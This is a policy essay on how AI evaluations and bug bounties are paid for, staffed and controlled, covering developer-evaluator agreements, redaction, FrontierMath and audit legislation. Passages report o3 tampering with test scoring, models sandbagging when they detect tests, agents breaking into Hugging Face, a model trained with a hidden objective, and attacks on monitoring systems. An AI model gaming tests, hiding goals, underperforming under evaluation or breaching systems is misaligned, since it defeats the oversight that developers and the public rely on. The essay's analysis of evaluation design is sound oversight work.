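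A prize that only the first successful team can win also discourages effort. If ten equally skilled teams expect somebody to win the $50,000, each can expect $5,000 on average, and a team that thinks it is behind has little reason to continue. The developer would learn more from three different jailbreaks than from one, but only the first is paid. An earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), partly addressed this with a $10,000 second prize for the first team to succeed with several prompts.

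The two companies' pages for their current biology bounties don't give the number of attempts, accepted claims or payments. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the safeguards withstood ten hours of skilled work or a thousand, or how often a company rejected a claim that the hunter thought was valid.

### Work that a bounty doesn't buy

A hunter who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing and usually files no report. But a company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release also needs to know about the unsuccessful searches.

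Bounties also leave some components less thoroughly searched than others. Hunters search where they expect to find flaws, and most of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees preferred technology they already knew. Suppose one component has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would cost the company $10 million, and a proper search costs $3,000. The search is worth up to $200,000 to the company, but with a $50,000 bounty it is worth only $1,000 to a hunter, so nobody does it. To get the component searched, the company could raise the bounty above $150,000 or pay someone $3,000 to do the search.

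This problem is worst in older programmes, as the easy finds run out. Sridhar and Ng found that a programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile. That could mean the software had become safer, or only that the bounties no longer justified the effort of finding the remaining flaws.

A bounty's scope also limits which flaws researchers look for. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the two biology bounties cover only biological risks. OpenAI will consider some unlisted flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Evidence that a model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test would probably not qualify, because there may be no specific fix. Yet this behavior could undermine every other test of that model.

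### Limiting the company's discretion

When a company publishes its severity rules before the search starts, hunters can more easily predict the reward and spot a broken promise. In its security bounty, Anthropic also applies the rules in force when the hunter submitted the report, so it can't lower the reward after seeing the flaw. But someone still has to apply the published table, and Google's table lists only maximum rewards. Very precise rules also encourage hunters to write reports that meet the definition of "critical" without being important.

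Platforms such as HackerOne offer to mediate disputes, but mediators generally can't overrule the company. Thirteen of the 56 hunters in Akgul and colleagues' first survey listed mediation as a useful feature. Five interviewees had positive views of it, mostly because a mediator could explain a technical point to the company. Eight had negative views, and four argued that platforms favour the companies that pay them. An auditor who wants to keep a client is in a similar position.

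Hunters can also warn each other. Ten interviewees used published reports to judge how a programme treats people, which gives companies a reason to protect their reputation. The biology bounties' non-disclosure agreements weaken this check. Companies have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but they could publish their response times and the number of claims, rejections and disputes without describing any jailbreak.

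Letting hunters appeal to an independent reviewer would go further. Suppose a hunter thinks a flaw deserves $5,000, the company pays $1,000, and the loser of an appeal pays the reviewer's $500 fee. A hunter with an 80% chance of winning gains $3,100 on average by appealing, while one with a 5% chance loses $275. The fee would therefore discourage most hopeless appeals, and the company would have less to gain from grading unfairly. Or the company could commit to a fixed pool of rewards, so that rejecting one hunter's report saved it nothing.

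To settle a disputed duplicate, the reviewer would need access to a dated record of the earlier report, even if the company's own staff found the flaw. To judge a jailbreak, the reviewer would need the version of the model that the hunter tested, the harmful questions and enough knowledge of biology to assess the answers. The company holds the model and the questions, and few people outside AI companies and governments are likely to have both the expertise and permission to see them.

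## How AI developers pay for and control outside testing

Bug hunters choose where to search, but a developer that wants a particular model searched for a particular danger usually invites an evaluator to do it. The evaluator's work includes elicitation, repeated attempts and reading transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did during a test), and it takes computing power and experts' time.

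Extra effort by the evaluator can change a model's score a lot. Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks and a model completes each one on 5% of its attempts. With one attempt per task, the model scores about 5%. With ten attempts, any one of which can solve the task, it scores about 40%. If the evaluator first doubles the success rate per attempt by spending a week improving the model's instructions and tools, the score rises to about 65%. A real attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can also try ten times, so a report of 5% would understate the danger. But at $20 an attempt, the test costs $20,000 with ten attempts per task, compared with $2,000 with one.

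According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models before their release in 2025 than it had been given for earlier models, and it expected that more elicitation would produce higher scores. That expectation was METR's judgement, not the result of a second, longer test, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores would have been. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

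METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, which makes reading transcripts more important. If a model passes 30 of 100 attempts but tampers with the scoring in ten of those 30, an evaluator who looks only at the totals will report a pass rate of 30% instead of 20%. They will also miss the tampering, which may be the more worrying result.

Reading records can take longer than testing. In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, sent investigators to OpenAI to investigate the incident. They planned to stay two days, but the investigation took six. They noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent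 reviews*. If they had stopped after two days, they would have had incomplete records.

Some evaluators have had longer than three days. METR lists two exercises in 2026, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI, in which one or two people spent three weeks attacking the systems that the developer uses to monitor its own AI agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, but we can't tell from them how many a three-day test would have missed.

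### Cash, free computing and donations

METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free computing from them. Its founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several developers also give it free access for research when it isn't evaluating anything for them. A developer that fell out with METR could therefore disrupt METR's ordinary research as well as its evaluations.

METR's money comes mainly from donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. CNBC reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR's *Why donate?* says it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But other donors can have preferences too, and someone who donates because they fear AI may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one.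 Having many donors helps limit this influence.

AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage directs, similarly refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, and it took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It does accept credits for using models from six companies, including Google DeepMind.

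Free computing credits affect an evaluator's effort differently from cash. In the hacking test above, going from ten attempts per task to a hundred raises the computing bill from $20,000 to $200,000. An evaluator with free credits doesn't pay that bill, so it has less reason to stop early. But it would have to find $200,000 elsewhere if the developer withdrew the credits after a dispute.

Anthropic pays cash to one of its evaluators, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. It said it was funding Faculty because the work was important and urgent. CNBC's coverage includes nothing from Anthropic about the amount or the terms. Anthropic had earlier written in a blog post that it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. OpenAI offers its assessors cash or credits, which some decline. News coverage of OpenAI's latest agreements dealt mostly with access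 and doesn't make clear which evaluators are taking payment.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. It traces every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, about two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and developers fund some of the evaluators whose work they cite.

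The study also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplies much of the funding, a concentration greater than chance would produce. For example, Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a single grant of more than $22 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in October 2026. An evaluator that turns down developers' money may therefore come to depend on one foundation, and several evaluators could lose their funding at once if that foundation changed its priorities.

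These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose. They also count each evaluation once, whether it took two days or four months, so the 68% isn't the developers' share of the effort. No study seems to have measured how pay terms change the effort of AI evaluators, for instance whether paid evaluators run more attempts or read more transcripts than unpaid ones. The closest field evidence still comes from other trades, such as pollution auditing in Gujarat.

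### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was developing three tiers of access for evaluators. According to CNA, evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public. The third tier has similar publication rights and also gives evaluators access similar to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far.

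Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Its staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

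METR had much less information for an earlier review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions a version of the report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A company chooses what to put in its answers, while someone with access to its systems can also come across things they wouldn't have known to ask about.

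SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic told Reuters that it approves new evaluators' reports because the evaluators are still learning how its models operate and establishing a working relationship.

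That is understandable, but a new evaluator then needs Anthropic's goodwill both to publish and to move up a tier. This gives the evaluators with the least freedom the strongest incentive to please the company. There is no sign that SecureBio has softened its findings, but readers have less reason to rule out softening in a first-tier report than in one of METR's.

Anthropic says that evaluators should have no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Paying Faculty needn't conflict with this, since Accenture could easily do without the fee. METR meets the financial condition, but operational independence is harder for a team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers.

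### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four research organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises what each organisation will do.

- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. It can query saved versions of the model and set its own priorities within that run. The two sides have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
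- *Apollo Research* will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- *Transluce* will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.
- *Goodfire* will study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

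Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much reason to believe they are safe. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic because both involve six people on site. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes some of the limits on Apollo.

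| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest names |
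| Conclusions | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo reaches its own |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo, or ask for redactions, merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may find it hard to tell when an unfavourable finding is the reason, because almost anything about an unreleased model is confidential and much of it would be of some use to a competitor.

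Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can report this if it can find it in the logs. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI, and if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or grudge, but readers may learn that something is missing without learning what it is.

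Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope of its agreement with METR would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR wrote then that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Spending four months on four claims may produce better evidence on each than spreading the same time over the whole company. The danger lies in who picks the claims and the training run. If OpenAI's largest run shows no problem but a smaller one does, METR could do excellent work and still miss it. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and expects to make more, so evaluators who hope for a wider scope in the second phase have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI during the first.

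### Who edits the report

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

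The Hugging Face investigation shows how a developer can influence a report without having a veto over it. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they disclosed that when drafting, editing and redacting, they took into account the risk that a harsh experience would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

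CNBC reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work, so a fee can't have given it a reason to consider how OpenAI would feel about the report. METR and Redwood also seem to have cared about more than being invited back themselves. They wanted outside investigations to continue, which is a respectable aim but still gave them a reason to consider OpenAI's reaction. Without the earlier drafts, it is impossible to judge how much this affected the text.

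Redaction can also affect a report whose conclusions the developer accepts. In November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had examined internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

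Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote, accepting that this made it harder for others to check METR's work. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might also have shown competitors how to speed up, which would have increased the risks that METR was worried about. The second reason makes the argument stronger than an appeal to trade secrets alone. But the redactions still leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and a second team could check the estimate only if Anthropic gave it the same data.

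The case suggests that a developer with control over redactions may allow an awkward conclusion to be published. While METR was still working, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and METR then found that Anthropic had sped up. But this is only one case, and not a very hard test, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and some investors may have liked the finding.

### When the developer can see the test

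A developer can also influence a measurement by helping to create the test. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is the best-known case. The nonprofit research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%.

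OpenAI helped to fund the math benchmark FrontierMath, but this did not emerge until the o3 announcement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI had signed an agreement that prevented it from revealing the funding sooner. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, though most of the mathematicians had reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. As the dispute grew in early 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI accepted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

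OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. A developer can also gain from seeing a test without training on it. For example, it could try several versions of a model on the problems and announce only the best score. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested the model on a holdout set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen.

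A small holdout set can expose a large exaggeration in a model's score but not a modest one. Suppose the set has 50 problems that are as hard as the rest. A model that can really solve 25% of them will solve 12 or 13 on average, and will solve five or fewer less than 1% of the time. A score of five would therefore be strong evidence that the original 25% was inflated. But the same model will solve ten or fewer about a quarter of the time, so a score of ten would be weak evidence.

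Unlike an evaluator who tests a single model, Epoch AI created a test that other developers could also use, partly with OpenAI's money. The funding did not make the test questions worse. The arrangement was troubling because OpenAI was also one of the companies being tested and had seen many of the answers, and the people who might have objected didn't know this.

### The evaluators' conditions and the White House accord

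Evaluators and other researchers have proposed their own terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, lists five conditions for developers to meet. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October.

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Developers shouldn't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that is contingent on their findings.
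2. Each developer should take in several evaluators with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Redaction should be limited in time and serve only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Developers shouldn't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that they can count on even after reaching them.
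5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Like the similar ban for accountants, the rule on contingent pay might prohibit some payments for accuracy, such as a bonus for finding planted faults. The fourth condition goes further than the accountants' rules because it covers what happens after a critical report, when a client can punish an evaluator without breaking any contract.

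Neither developer's arrangement fully meets the fifth condition. The letter allows exceptions to protect the data of customers and other third parties, but Anthropic also withholds model architecture. OpenAI's list of authorised staff is further from what the signatories intended. The signatories cite the AEF-1 standard, which developers are not obliged to use, as one example of how to write such conditions down. They cite work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early cases of its adoption, but acknowledge that far more needs to be done.

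The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary as well. It contains commitments on monitoring risks, internal controls, outside assessment and oversight by an independent board committee. The deadlines were set later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies have agreed to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting.

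A company can meet the December deadline for an auditor by signing a contract, because the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined. One company could hire a firm that helped design the controls it is now checking, another could give a firm with no ties to it six months and full access, and both would have met their commitment.

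### Trade secrets, staff contact and trust

Critics of the current arrangements worry most about access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

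Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. On this view, better contract clauses would only partly solve the problem. As long as the developer chooses its evaluators, it can replace one with another.

The developers' fears have some basis too. Evaluators see information that rivals would pay a lot for, and a small nonprofit may struggle to protect it. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI responded to complaints about access by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time, and says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the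 list.

Some ways to protect a developer's secrets would make evaluators more dependent on that developer. One proposal in the negotiations would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks but leave the evaluator with only one developer to please and no other to compare it with. Anthropic's separation of the METR team from its colleagues addresses part of the same risk while limiting evaluators' independence less. Another proposal, to have the developer's employees observe evaluators at work, could discourage staff from speaking freely.

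In October, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators who are allowed to interview staff may not learn much from them, whatever the reason for the firings.

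## How to commission AI testing so that effort is rewarded

Gujarat's reform changed who paid the pollution auditors, who chose them, how much they earned and whether anyone checked their readings. Anyone who commissions AI tests faces the same choices, and a mistake in one isn't offset by good decisions on the rest.

### Who pays

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay, since it knows when a model will be ready and can sign a contract quickly. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would keep this arrangement but restrict it. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and neither any payment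 nor its amount could depend on the audit's results.

This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't set a minimum fee or stop the developer from replacing a critical auditor the following year. The bill may also never become law. The House referred it to committee in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for safety rules for the most advanced models, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

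With a pooled fund, a developer would no longer choose its evaluator or pay it directly. Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, each large AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. But if contributions are voluntary, a large contributor can threaten to leave. If three members spent $20 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion, the fund would collect $80 million, including $50 million from the largest spender. The fund's managers might hesitate to send that company the toughest evaluator.

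A compulsory levy would remove the threat. It needs a law and a regulator able to collect the money and spend it well. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more auditors.

They also call insurers natural clients for auditors, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. But an insurer only cares about losses it has to cover. Suppose a test would halve the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, and the developer's policy pays out at most $500 million. The test is worth $250 million to society but only $2.5 million to the insurer. Insurers also currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, according to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), so independent testing may have to come before the insurance that is supposed to pay for it.

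Customers have a different problem, which is how to share the cost of a test. If ten hospital groups would each gain $100,000 from a test that costs $500,000, the test is worth doing, but none of them will buy it alone. Each would prefer to read a report someone else paid for.

A government can run tests that benefit everyone, as well as pay for them. A bill by the congressmen Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers could generally release a model only after acting on its recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer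 could release the model anyway, so an agency with too few staff would let models through without anyone having judged them safe.

A government or insurer that pays for testing can also control the measurement. An insurer could order a test that covers only insured losses, or use a harsh report to justify a higher premium. A government that wants its own companies to win a technological race could limit the scope of the test or classify the results. Whoever chooses which risks to test for has this kind of influence, whether or not they pay for the testing. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, notes in a paper that industry proposals for outside testing mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

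Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any single payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The case for a pool or levy is based mainly on auditing in other industries.

### A simulation of evaluators who charge developers

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which an evaluator earns money from the companies it ranks. Six imaginary AI companies competed for users over 40 monthly rounds. In one version, the companies could pay the evaluator for up to ten attempts at a test each round, with only the best score counting. They could also buy early information about new tests.

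When the simulated companies followed fixed rules, paid evaluation raised market concentration by 0.041 on a standard index from 0 to 1, over 30 runs. When language models made the companies' decisions, the index fell by 0.029 over two runs. The first change could easily be due to chance, and two runs are too few to show much.

In both runs with language models, the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened slightly. Publishing only the best of several attempts may explain this. If random variation moves a score by about two points in either direction, the best of ten attempts will be about three points above the model's true average. Requiring every attempt to be published would remove this advantage.

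The simulation is a weak guide to commissioning an audit. Its evaluator runs a public leaderboard and never has to decide whether to work harder or soften a report. Dave and colleagues present it as a way to generate hypotheses, and they make no predictions about real markets.

### Who picks the evaluator

Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator. But Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, while Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. They put Apollo Research's staff at 15 to 20 and METR's at 21 to 50. Organisations also specialise, so a team that is good at detecting deception may know little about viruses.

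Suppose three teams can test for biological risks. If one is embedded at the developer's main rival and another lacks the necessary security clearance, only one team is left in the draw. Even if all three were eligible, the developer would have to reveal its secrets to a new team each time, and each team would need weeks to learn the developer's systems.

Choosing only the second team at random would be easier, because a team that repeats a tenth of the tests needs less time and less access to the company. The developer could keep the same lead evaluator for several models without knowing who would check that evaluator's work. To fill the lead role, a fund could propose three qualified evaluators and let the developer reject one if it gives written reasons. This would protect real secrets but make the lead evaluator somewhat less independent.

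The shortage of evaluators also weakens legal requirements. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires companies that sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. A company could get the second exemption by offering very little money or time, so regulators need to see what it offered and to whom. The *FRONTIER Act*'s strictest requirement would likewise start only after the government had licensed a verifier with room for a client. That requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

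Competition among verifiers improves accuracy only if whoever chooses the verifier wants accuracy. In Chile, where drivers chose the inspection station, competition made the stations more lenient. Similarly, a verifier with a record of finding problems might attract a regulator but put off a developer. Supporters of the bill expect a market for verification to develop, and Policy Gradients argues that licensed verifiers would compete on their track records, an idea that Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023. Having more verifiers would also make random assignment easier.

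*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends accreditation and help with matching evaluators to companies. An accrediting body that already does the matching could also run the random draw.

### Paying for work that leaves a record

A fixed fee can pay for specified work if someone can check that it was done. A contract might require ten attempts at each of 400 tasks, a set number of days for elicitation, and a record of every attempt. The record should include the exact model version, the instructions and tools the model had, the full transcript, and the evaluator's reason for excluding any run from the results.

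The evaluator has to make these records during the test, because it could write a convincing log afterwards. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues, in discussing the *FRONTIER Act*, that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The bill would require the largest developers and their verifiers to keep the verifiers' reports and supporting materials for at least five years. California's new law requires auditors to keep theirs for ten, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. If the only copy is on the developer's computers, the developer can limit who reads it, so an outside party should hold another.

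Producing logs takes little work compared with running the tests, but logs mainly show how much testing was done. To judge its quality, someone has to repeat part of the work.

Not all work can be repeated this way. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes producing facts, such as how often a model can break into a system, from analysing evidence, such as whether a company's argument that its model is safe holds up. A second team can rerun a hacking test and compare results, but two careful reviewers of a safety argument may disagree because the question is hard. Paying them to agree would mostly encourage them to guess each other's opinions. A fixed fee and a published explanation of their reasoning suit these reviews better.

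### Testing evaluators with planted flaws

Agreement between two teams can also mislead, since both may miss the same problem. If both teams test a model with a deliberately planted flaw, the commissioner can compare their findings with a known answer.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the systems that score AI answers during training. They then asked four teams that didn't know the goal to investigate the model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not.

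The exercise shows that skilled people can find a hidden flaw of this type. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of skill from that of access, and when an evaluator has little access, their score partly reflects what the client withheld. The exercise also covered only one hidden goal, which researchers had planted. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may leave different traces.

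Planted flaws seem more useful for deciding who is qualified than for setting each bonus. Suppose an accrediting body gives evaluators five flawed models and requires them to find the flaw in at least four. A team that finds such flaws 80% of the time has a 74% chance of passing, and a team that finds them 40% of the time has a 9% chance. But a team that finds them 60% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance, so five models are too few to separate good teams from mediocre ones. The body should also include some ordinary models, because otherwise an evaluator could do well by reporting a flaw every time.

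An evaluator that knows it is taking an exam will probably try harder than usual. Secretly swapping a flawed model into a real job would measure ordinary effort, but the developer would have to help with the swap and might tell the evaluator. Somebody also has to pay to train the flawed models and make sure nobody releases one by mistake. The accrediting body, not the developer, should hold the answers.

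### The case against any bonus

Even an accuracy bonus offered in good faith could discourage the most valuable findings. Suppose one team discovers that a model behaves dangerously only after several days of continuous work. A second team, given one day, doesn't see the behavior, and the first team loses its bonus because the results disagree. The first team may stick to the standard tests next time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about unmeasured tasks applies strongly here, because much of an evaluator's job is to notice problems that nobody listed in advance.

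It is also unclear how much the money would add. Many evaluators work for nonprofits and chose the job because they worry about AI, and the Gujarat experiment couldn't isolate the effect of its accuracy bonus.

A complete ban is also easier to enforce, because outsiders can understand "no payment depends on the result" without studying a formula. The *FRONTIER Act* uses nearly those words for its yearly audits. A bonus for matching a second team might break that rule, the accountants' rules, and the evaluators' own proposed conditions.

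An alternative is to let an evaluator's accuracy affect its future work. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, the government could order a new assessment to try to reproduce a verifier's findings, and it would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. But a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The bill has no comparable penalty for false alarms, so a cautious verifier might recommend dozens of fixes to protect itself. The bill would also shield verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct, so the risk of losing their licence would be their main reason to be careful.

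On balance, the first priorities are an adequate fixed fee, logs of the work, and repeating randomly chosen tests. A modest bonus makes sense for tests that another team can repeat, but not for open-ended investigation.

### A worked contract

Suppose a developer wants to know how well a new model can hack into computer systems. The developer signs a contract for 400 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a cost of $20 per attempt. An outside body, perhaps an accrediting organisation, receives all the money before the tests start, keeps a copy of the logs and acts as referee.

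| Part of the contract | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fixed fee for the first team's staff | $500,000 |
| Minimum computing budget for the tests | $80,000 |
| Second team repeats 40 tasks chosen at random | $68,000 |
| Accuracy bonus | $100,000 |
| Referee and storage of logs | $40,000 |
| Total | $788,000 |

The first team can spend the computing budget only on tests, so it gains nothing by stopping early. The referee draws the 40 tasks after the first team has submitted its results. The second team gets ten attempts at each task but prepares the model in its own way. If it reran the first team's instructions, it would confirm the numbers but not find out whether better instructions would have raised them.

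Suppose that, as in the earlier hacking example, careful elicitation raises the share of tasks the model solves within ten attempts from about 40% to 65%, and that it costs the first team $50,000 in staff time. On the 40 repeated tasks, a careless first team would report about 16 solved, while a careful second team would solve about 26.

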